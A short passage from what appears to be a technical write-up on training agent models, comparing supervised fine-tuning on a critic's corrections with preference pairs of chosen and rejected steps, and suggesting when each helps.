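A rejected side should also help when the critic is no better than the student. SFT then pulls the student towards the critic's level, but a pair can still show which of two mediocre steps is better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that pairs can improve a model even when SFT on the same weak data makes it worse. The trained models had eight billion parameters, while the two responses in each pair came from a three-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For agents, this could matter most when a student corrects its own runs, as long as its corrections are better than the steps they replace.

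With a stronger critic, the table suggests using the corrections for SFT first, then running the student again and building pairs only from the mistakes it still makes. After SFT, the student will rarely take many of the steps rejected in the old runs, so training on pairs that make those steps even less likely would improve it little.
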